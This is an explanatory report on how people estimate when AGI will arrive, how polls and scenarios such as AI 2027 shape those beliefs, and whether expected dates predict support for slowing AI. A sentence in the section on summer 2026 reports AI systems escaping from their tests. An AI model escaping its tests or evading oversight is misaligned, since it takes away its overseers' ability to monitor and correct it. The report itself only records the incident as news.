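# Public beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and how fiction shapes them

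## Arrival dates, speed of change, and the difference between a forecast and a story

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Nobody knows when it will arrive. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters give dates ranging from the next few years to the next century, and members of the public have their own expectations, some of which may come from films and novels. Commentators often assume that the date people expect determines which AI policies they support. On this view, a voter who expects AGI in three years will want governments to regulate AI or slow it down, while a voter who expects it in fifty will see no hurry. Researchers can test that claim only if they separate several things that people often conflate when they talk about "when AGI comes".

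### What the words mean

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The phrase still has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, lists eight definitions. They range from doing most jobs as well as a typical person to changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, criticise the "constantly moving goalpost" and propose a fixed one, which is to match the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They measure this with tests of ten abilities, such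 as memory and reasoning. They deliberately leave out economic usefulness, so a machine could pass their tests and still be unable to replace many workers.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a person's belief about when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. People with short timelines expect it soon, and people with long ones expect it decades from now. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development by law, treaty or agreement among companies.

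Takeoff speed is how fast AI and society change around the arrival of AGI. Specialists measure it in at least two ways, both of which Sarma and colleagues describe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would feel very fast to anyone living through it.

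AGI could arrive well before it changes the wider economy. A company might reach superintelligence inside its own laboratory while hospitals and shops carried on as before. American manufacturers needed two to four decades to turn electric power into higher productivity across their sector. Although software spreads faster than wiring, Sarma and colleagues conclude from this delay that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

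### Early or late, gradual or sudden

A person can hold any belief about when AGI will arrive alongside any belief about takeoff speed. The futures in this table are imaginary, and the years are there only to make them concrete.

| | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | AGI arrives in 2029. Firms take it up office by office, and by 2040 legislators are on their third attempt at the rules. | AGI arrives in 2029 in one company's laboratory. Its successors reach superintelligence the next spring, before the first parliamentary hearing ends. |
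| **Late arrival** | AI improves a little every year until 2065, when historians begin to argue about which year AGI arrived. | AI remains ordinary office software for forty years. In 2065 a new method turns up, and superintelligence follows within months. |

Someone who tells a pollster "2029" might expect either future in the top row. Someone who expects the future at bottom right has a long timeline and a good reason to want rules written well in advance.

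Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same grid in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many at the company thought early arrival with slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. They expected coordination among developers to be easier if AGI came soon, and they worried that holding back progress would create a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. Altman's argument depends on the further claim that waiting makes a sudden takeoff more likely. Without that claim, late arrival with slow takeoff would seem safer still, since it allows more years of preparation. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people believing the claim. Whether or not Altman was right, his example matters for the link between dates and policy because he took early AGI seriously and concluded that it might be better for AGI to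 come early.

He also wrote that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. So "slowdown" can mean delaying arrival or stretching out the period after it, and a person might favour one and oppose the other.

### How a timeline becomes a number

Pollsters can simply ask for a year, but a bare year hides how unsure the person is. They can name a year and ask how probable AGI is by then. Or they can name a probability and ask for the year. When the probability is 50%, the answer is that person's median arrival date: the date by which they think AGI as likely as not to have arrived. (Survey reports also use "median" for the middle answer when all respondents are lined up in order, which is a different thing.)

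Asking for a probability and asking for a year produce different forecasts, although both should elicit the same belief. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), those given fixed years and asked for probabilities made later forecasts than those given fixed probabilities and asked for years.

Beliefs about AGI also tend to have a long tail of late dates. Machine learning researchers sampled in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. The 47 years between the last two dates are almost twice the 26 years between the first two. A long tail pulls the median away from the mode, the single most likely year. The numbers below are invented to show how.

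| Year (invented example) | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 6% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 2% each year | 80% by 2050 |
| After 2050, or never | 20% in all | |

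A forecaster might consider 2029 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but see only a 20% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year. The same forecaster's median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, might be the end of 2035. If the forecaster later moves the median to 2033, a reporter who remembers "2029" and now hears "2033" will write that the expert has postponed AGI by four years. The reporter has compared the old most likely year with the new median, which is two years earlier than the old median.

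The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in that year. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared its old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. His forecast did move later, but by less than a reader counting from 2027 would think. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, so the reporters were not wholly to blame.

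### How much the wording matters

In an early large survey on the subject, published in 2019 through GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. In a 2017 pilot on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, they had asked about "human-level AI", meaning systems as intelligent as an average human, and the median answers were 44%, 62% and 83% over the same spans.

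The sample and the year changed along with the definition, so these two surveys cannot show how much of the ten-point difference in the first figure came from the new wording. The direction is also odd, because the 2018 wording sets, if anything, the higher bar, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities.

Zhang and Dafoe found a larger gap. When they combined the American public's answers using Grace and colleagues' method for AI researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definition could explain a 35-year gap. One reason they gave was that their pilot had used the researchers' definition and found similar optimism. But the pilot question they print requires only the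 intelligence of an average human, so the pilot does not show that their doubt is justified, though it may be.

AI researchers' own forecasts are better evidence that wording matters. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey behind that 2061 figure, they gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only within 122. Since jobs are made of tasks, it is hard to see why some jobs would stay beyond the reach of such machines for another 77 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same pattern in a 2023 survey, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes the time businesses need to put the technology to use. Respondents may well have taken it that way, although *Thousands of AI Authors* presents both dates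 as the year when automation becomes feasible.

Zhang and Dafoe also ran a survey experiment in which they asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroyed. They randomly assigned respondents to versions of the question that said this would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years, or that gave no date. According to the GovAI appendix, the answers did not differ reliably between the groups, and about a quarter of each group said they did not know. The experiment varied the period in the question, not people's own timelines, so it only hints that dates may matter less than commentators think.

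### Four kinds of text about the future

People meet claims about AGI in several kinds of writing, and it would be a mistake to hold them all to one standard.

A forecaster gives a probability for an event that others can check, such as a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If 2029 ends without AGI, the forecaster has not failed, because they gave that outcome an 80% chance. Readers can judge many such forecasts together by checking whether the events someone gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. No expert has such a record for AGI.

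A scenario is a dated, detailed account of one possible future, written to inform and not only to entertain. Each added detail makes the whole account less likely to come true. If ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only about 11%. Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and others, accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says the team tried to get the main course of events right and filled in particulars that it knew to be unlikely. Picking the most likely event at every step would have made the story too calm to be realistic. Lifland imagines an upheaval with a 3% chance of happening in any month. The most likely course for each month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such upheaval over two years is about 52%. A single far-fetched detail is therefore a weak objection to a scenario.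 A stronger objection is that one step could not lead to the next, or that the main dates and speeds are badly off.

An author who presents a policy proposal as a story is arguing that if governments or companies took certain steps, a particular result would follow and people would be better off. The author need not think the events are probable. The proposal fails if the measure would not have the promised effect or if no government could plausibly adopt it, but not merely because governments ignore it. Readers have reason to be careful, because an author who controls the plot can make opponents give way whenever the policy requires it.

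Novelists do not claim that events will happen by a particular date, so the passage of time cannot prove a novel wrong. They can still anticipate real developments. Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with exploring cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they existed. However, they list only the successes, and without a count of the misses we cannot judge how well the genre anticipates the future.

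In practice, the boundaries between forecasts, scenarios and stories are loose. An author may intend a document as a forecast, while an official uses it as a planning exercise and a critic reads it as science fiction. Sarma and colleagues themselves advise officials to treat forecasts as scenarios, and to prepare for any plausible and serious outcome without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### The questions at issue

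Limited evidence points both ways on whether people's AGI timelines affect the policies they want. Sarma and colleagues mention policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Among Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, support for developing high-level machine intelligence was strongly correlated with expecting it to turn out well (0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Their chapter doesn't give a correlation between support and the expected arrival date. If people's policy views depend mostly on whether they expect a good outcome, convincing them that AGI is near may change few minds about regulation.

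Critics who call forecasts of AGI "speculative" or "science fiction" may mean that the event is improbable, that the evidence is thin, or that serious people should not spend time on it. Every date for AGI, including a late one such as 2100, is speculative in the sense that nobody has seen AGI arrive. Researchers can measure whether such labels make people think the event is less likely or only make them less willing to discuss it.

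One reason stories about AI show change happening so fast is that the top right corner of the grid above is far easier to turn into a plot than the bottom left. Stories can change what people believe without giving them arguments, which psychologists call narrative persuasion. People may also judge a future likely because it would make a good story, a tendency known as good-story bias. A film that gives no dates could leave viewers' timelines unchanged and still lead them to expect a sudden takeoff.

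## What the public expects and whether it wants AI slowed

In the middle of 2023, at least half of American adults expected AI to reach "general intelligence" within two years, and 71% supported government regulation that would slow AI development. Both figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, began in 2021. The institute argued that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for laws on AI. That may be true, but these two figures can't establish it, because they don't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to want a slowdown.

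### The dates people give

For its AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute questioned 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 that summer, with a margin of error of about three percentage points each time. The median answers in 2023 were two years until AGI, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. Respondents put AGI before human-level AI, probably because many took "general intelligence" to mean something weaker, such as a chatbot that can talk about anything. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and one respondent in ten thought it was already sentient. The institute deliberately left the terms undefined to record how the public understood them. The two-year figure is therefore a poor guide to when people expected AI that could do most of their work.

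Support for slowing AI was broad. In the same year, 49% said development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. A six-month pause had 69% support, a ban on AGI smarter than humans 63%, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems 64%. The institute also found that 71% agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI, but 37% agreed with the reversed statement opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, which suggests that some respondents agreed with whichever statement they were shown, so the true majority is probably smaller than 71%.

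Two years later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had led the 2023 call for a six-month pause, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll that did define its terms. The pollster Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, from running research projects to managing a company's strategy, and that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental work. After reading these definitions, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

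The institute and its pollster describe the same answers differently. The institute says the public sees superhuman AI as "slightly farther off", while Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), calls the timeline "much longer". Three more years is long compared with two, but short compared with the decades that many AI researchers expect.

More surprisingly, few respondents in Bryson Gillette's survey believed that superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI, even though they had just read that many AI researchers think it could do so within months or even weeks. Many Americans, then, seem to expect AGI to arrive early but don't expect a very sudden takeoff.

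Swedes gave very different answers. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report a survey they ran between June and October 2024. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 took part. When asked whether AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, 72% said it would not, and about 13% expected it within ten years. When asked about superintelligent machines beyond human control, 66% said AI would never lead to them, and about 10% expected them within ten years.

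The wording explains some of this scepticism. A Swede who thinks no robot will ever cut hair as well as a barber has to answer "will not", even if they expect AI to do office work soon. More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do every job (28%), so at least some must have imagined a superintelligence that humans couldn't control but that still wouldn't replace every worker. Fors Connolly and colleagues also point out that AI researchers give far later dates when asked about occupations rather than tasks. The format matters too, since respondents had to decide whether the event would happen at all before they could choose a period.

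The Swedish researchers worry that governments may invest too little in long-term safety if the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely. Like the Sentience Institute, which argues in the opposite direction, they assume that public expectations about when AI will arrive affect policy. Their article does not analyze support for regulation, so it cannot test this assumption.

### Why the public looks both early and late

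In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

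The panel also estimated how long a task AI would manage, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The public's median was three hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already longer than the public's estimate for the end of the year.

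For AGI itself, the institute reports dates only from experts and superforecasters. Under its strict definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

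The median arrival date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which experts consider likely but not certain. Including the 20% chance that it does not moves the median to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Americans in AIMS expected AGI by about 2025, while the public in LEAP doesn't expect AI to do a day's programming until 2037, though that is surely an easier goal. AI improved a great deal in the three years between the surveys, which should have made people expect these advances sooner, so the time between the surveys cannot explain the difference. Undefined terms explain only part of it, because the Future of Life Institute's respondents had read a demanding definition and half of them still said two years.

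A better explanation may be that people answer questions about famous achievements differently from questions about measured quantities. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares experts and the public on 68 forecasts from earlier LEAP waves. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For a test of very hard mathematics, the experts' prediction of AI's score by 2030 was 25 points higher than the public's. Yet the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. These two views are hard to reconcile, but they make sense if "solves a great mathematical problem" makes people think of a headline and "score on a test" makes them think of gradual improvement.

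If this is right, people answer questions about "AGI" or "superhuman AI" from their general impression of how dramatic AI has become. Their answers may reveal little about the progress they would predict at work, in hospitals or in software. This explanation is a guess, though, and the samples also differ. Panel members who answer long questionnaires about AI may think harder about each answer than people who fill in one survey on a phone.

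LEAP's public members gave later dates for software than its experts and superforecasters did, and they were also more pessimistic. Only 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and nearly 70% of superforecasters.

### What the polls of 2026 asked

In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey three years earlier, 49% said "too fast" and 19% were unsure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers leave almost nobody out. Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, about 60% said "too fast", which makes the rise around five points rather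 than 15. Even this compares two differently worded questions.

People can also think AI is moving "too fast" without expecting AGI soon. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway where he works. He could lose his job to them decades before AGI arrives, or even if it never does. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in Albuquerque, expects AI to keep progressing fast but told the reporters that the speed did not bother her.

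How many Americans want more AI regulation depends on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of US citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. A 2025 survey included in Stanford HAI's review asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, and 41% chose "not far enough", 27% chose "too far", and about a third were not sure. People can want more regulation than they have now and still doubt what Congress would produce.

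Support for stopping or slowing AI is even more sensitive to the alternatives on offer. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI to inform policymakers, had likely voters choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced systems. A temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same kind of ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. The wording of the options also helped the standards, which were described as stopping AI from being used to create bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option without regulation left all responsibility for illegal use with the users.

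In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, an answer that combines two policies, and 64% supported an immediate pause until scientists had shown advanced AI to be safe. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support conflicting ones. The institute emphasises that only 5% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. But when Bryson Gillette asked about unrestricted development as one of several approaches, 39% of daily AI users supported it, as did 39% of those who knew least about what AI can do.

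Support for a pause is lower when the question also gives a reason to continue. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked adults in six countries whether AI was already advanced enough that work on more powerful systems should pause, or whether work should continue because of the benefits. In the United States, 48% favored a pause, 31% favored continuing and 22% were unsure, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, according to the Ukrainian outlet irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

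Many Americans seem to want AI development slowed, but not to a slower pace than China's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans who would slow AI but not stop it, most of whom also think the country must develop it faster than China does. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between the two goals in a December 2025 poll, and eight in ten preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to keep the country ahead of China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*).

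Research groups with a stake in AI policy paid for some of the most quoted polls. These polls point in the same direction as those by broadcasters and universities, but they often show larger majorities and use questions that describe the dangers first. The table compares the polls of the past year.

| Who ran or commissioned the poll | When and whom | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, with the pollster Bryson Gillette | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | 64% for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe |
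| Fox News | Dec 2025, 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 for careful development, 2 in 10 for rapid advance |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | Feb–March 2026, 1,330 US citizens | 65% say the government has regulated AI too little |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 78% for mandatory standards, 8% for no regulation |
| Politico, with Public First, as reported by Blaze Media | 13–15 Sept 2026, 2,064 US adults | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
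| CBS News, with YouGov | 16–18 Sept 2026, 2,051 US adults | Slow AI down, but do not stop it |
| AP-NORC, as reported by the Los Angeles Times | Published Oct 2026, US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

Between July and September 2026, AI was often in the news for alarming reasons. AI systems escaped from their tests, and in September current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown. These events could have changed what the public wants without changing when it expects AGI. To measure their effect, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question, in the same words, in June and October. No two polls in the table meet these conditions.

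The closest comparison on pace is a January 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. AP-NORC's October figure of 64% is slightly higher, but that poll asked all adults about the development of AI, not its use. Given these differences, the gap of about four points is not evidence that the incidents had an effect.

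Other pollsters have repeated questions over longer periods. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Worry was already growing before the summer. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. If worry has risen since June, some of that rise would probably have happened without the incidents.

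The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents at the end of September 2026 were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Without earlier results for comparison, the poll cannot show how much of this concern was new.

### Whether people want a slowdown because they expect AGI soon

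In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 64% wanted an immediate pause. All three patterns below would produce exactly those totals, so the totals alone are not enough to tell which pattern is correct.

| Imagined pattern | Support for a pause among the 49% who expect expert-level AI within two years | Support among the other 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Early dates go with wanting a pause | 100% | 29% |
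| No connection | 64% | 64% |
| Early dates go with not wanting a pause | 27% | 100% |

To find out which pattern is closest to the truth, the pollster would have to report support for a pause separately for people who gave early and late dates. Bryson Gillette's report breaks down support by party, age, income, education and knowledge of AI, but not by expected date. The other surveys described above do not publish this comparison either. The Sentience Institute's argument depends on a correlation between the public's expected dates and support for a pause, which the surveys cited for it do not report.

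Differences between groups give conflicting hints about whether expecting advanced AI is linked to wanting it stopped. In Bryson Gillette's data, 86% of the people who knew most about current AI expected companies to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who knew least. The most knowledgeable group was also more likely to want it halted until safe or never built, by 71% to 45%. College graduates were also more likely than others to expect expert-level AI, by 80% to 72%, but they were no more common among its opponents than in the population as a whole. None of these figures show when people expect the technology to arrive. In the Swedish survey, among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later dates for it.

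Researchers have tested other explanations much more, and found perceived risk to be the strongest. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from the 1,099 people in the AIMS survey of summer 2023. It measured perceived risk by how far people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. This measure correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans.

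They then used regression, which estimates how much one factor predicts an outcome when the others are held equal. They reported results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher supported slowing AI by 0.49 standard deviations more and bans by 0.59 more. Trust was a weaker predictor. Support for slowing AI was 0.18 lower among people with more trust in AI technology, 0.14 lower among those with more trust in AI companies, and 0.16 higher among those with more trust in government.

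Trust in government had a positive effect on support for a slowdown only once Bullock and colleagues held trust in companies and in AI equal. Their measure combined a direct question about trust in government with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Without those controls, the combined measure had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown, and the direct question alone had a negative one (−0.28). It would therefore be wrong to picture supporters of a slowdown as having unusual faith in government.

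Demographic factors and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the differences in people's policy views. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Bullock and colleagues did not include when people expected AGI to arrive, so their analysis does not measure how much that would have added. The Sentience Institute has published the raw data, so anyone could test this if the same respondents answered both sets of questions.

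Some of the strong link between perceived risk and support for bans may come from how the questions were asked. Every item in both measures asked for agreement, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. General dislike of AI could also raise both scores. Even so, perceived risk is not just a belief that AGI will arrive soon. Of the four risk statements, respondents agreed most with the one about harm to future generations, which someone who expects AGI in 2090 can also accept.

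Timelines might still affect support for slowing AI indirectly. A person who comes to believe that AGI is three years away may see more danger in AI and want it slowed for that reason. If so, a regression that controls for perceived risk would make the timeline look unimportant, because it would remove this indirect effect. A fair test would estimate the link between expected dates and policy support both with and without that control, though neither estimate could show which belief came first.

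Perceived risk also predicts support for regulating AI outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Unlike Bullock and colleagues, they found no reliable effect of trust in technology firms or in government. Differences between the two studies' questions may explain this, since a person who trusts AI companies can accept regulation more easily than a ban on their products.

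Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random. Respondents chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among people who found AI risky, thought its effects on society unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. The last group comes closest to people with short timelines, because AI that arrives after someone's death will not affect that person. But the group would also include a translator who has lost work to AI and has no opinion about AGI.

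In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to do harm were more likely to say the government had regulated it too little. This was the view of 83% of those who thought AI's impact on the country over ten years would be very negative, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Everyone was asked about the same ten years, so the 40-point gap comes from differences in what people expect AI to do in that time, though some pessimists may have pictured more powerful AI arriving within the decade than the optimists did. Similarly, CBS News found that worry about job losses was more common among people who want the government to restrict AI than among those who want it to promote AI.

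Party may also be starting to predict whether people want AI slowed. Bullock and colleagues found no effect of political orientation on support for slowing AI in 2023, and in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that the parties differed by only a few points on most safety measures. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. By then Donald Trump had spoken out against a slowdown, and liberals had become far more worried than conservatives about the end of humanity. If voters increasingly take their position on AI from their party, it may depend even less on when they expect AGI.

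Changes in AIMS responses over time are consistent with the Sentience Institute's argument but don't establish it. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner, and support for banning technologies related to AI sentience grew. But respondents also came to see AI as more of a threat, and ChatGPT was released during that period. Its release could have changed expected dates, fears and policy views without any of them causing the others. Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing the timelines of randomly chosen people and leaving other people's alone.

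## Experiments that told people AI would come sooner or later

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different dates for the loss of jobs to "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace people in a wide range of professions. People who read an early date were generally no more worried about job losses than people who read a late one, and no more supportive of government action.

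Zhang, who ran the 2018 survey of Americans with Allan Dafoe, had found something similar in three earlier experiments, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

### Three dates and a control group

Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date.

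All participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences. Reading a warning about job losses seems to have worried people a little, whatever year it gave.

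The press release is inconsistent about whether shorter timelines made people more anxious. It first says that they did, slightly. It later says that only the 2060 text raised worry by a statistically significant amount, and that readers of imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than readers of distant ones. The later statements agree with the abstract, so the opening is probably a loose description of the pooled result.

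These results also don't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. The 2060 group could differ reliably from the control group while the 2026 group narrowly failed to, even if the 2060 and 2026 groups hardly differed from each other.

Menon and Zhang's experiment is good evidence against a large effect of dates on support for these policies, but it could easily have missed a small one. If their four groups were equal, each had 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, a comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. An early date that raised support by three or four points would usually have gone unnoticed. Answers on a finer scale would narrow the margin somewhat.

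A more serious problem is that the texts may not have changed people's timelines. UC Merced reports that readers predicted automation "somewhat sooner", but also that the texts did not meaningfully alter their views on when job losses would occur. Both can be true only if the shift was small. If so, Menon and Zhang learned that giving people a date has little effect on them, but they could not test how coming to believe that AI will take most jobs in two years would affect someone's policy views.

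### Why psychologists expected dates to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people imagine distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Events can be distant in time or space, but also because they seem unlikely or involve people unlike oneself. A worker who thinks about automation in 2060 might picture "technological change", but one who thinks about it happening next year might picture a particular manager explaining that the accounts department is closing. If concrete pictures are more alarming, an early date should make people worry more and want the government to do something.

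The reasoning has two steps: a near date makes people picture an event more concretely, and the concrete picture changes their attitude to it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. It measured abstraction by whether people preferred to describe an action by its purpose or its mechanics. For example, a person can describe locking a door as keeping the house safe or as turning a key.

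A famous 1998 experiment by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that people gave more abstract answers when thinking about the distant future than the near future, with an effect of 0.92 standard deviations. A replication with 2,941 people found an effect of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. A randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than one thinking about the near future about 74% of the time with the original effect, and about 52% of the time with the new one.

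Calderon and colleagues used one questionnaire, and their participants averaged 22 years old, so their results don't refute every version of the theory. But if dates barely affect how concretely people think, there is little reason to expect them to affect policy views in that way.

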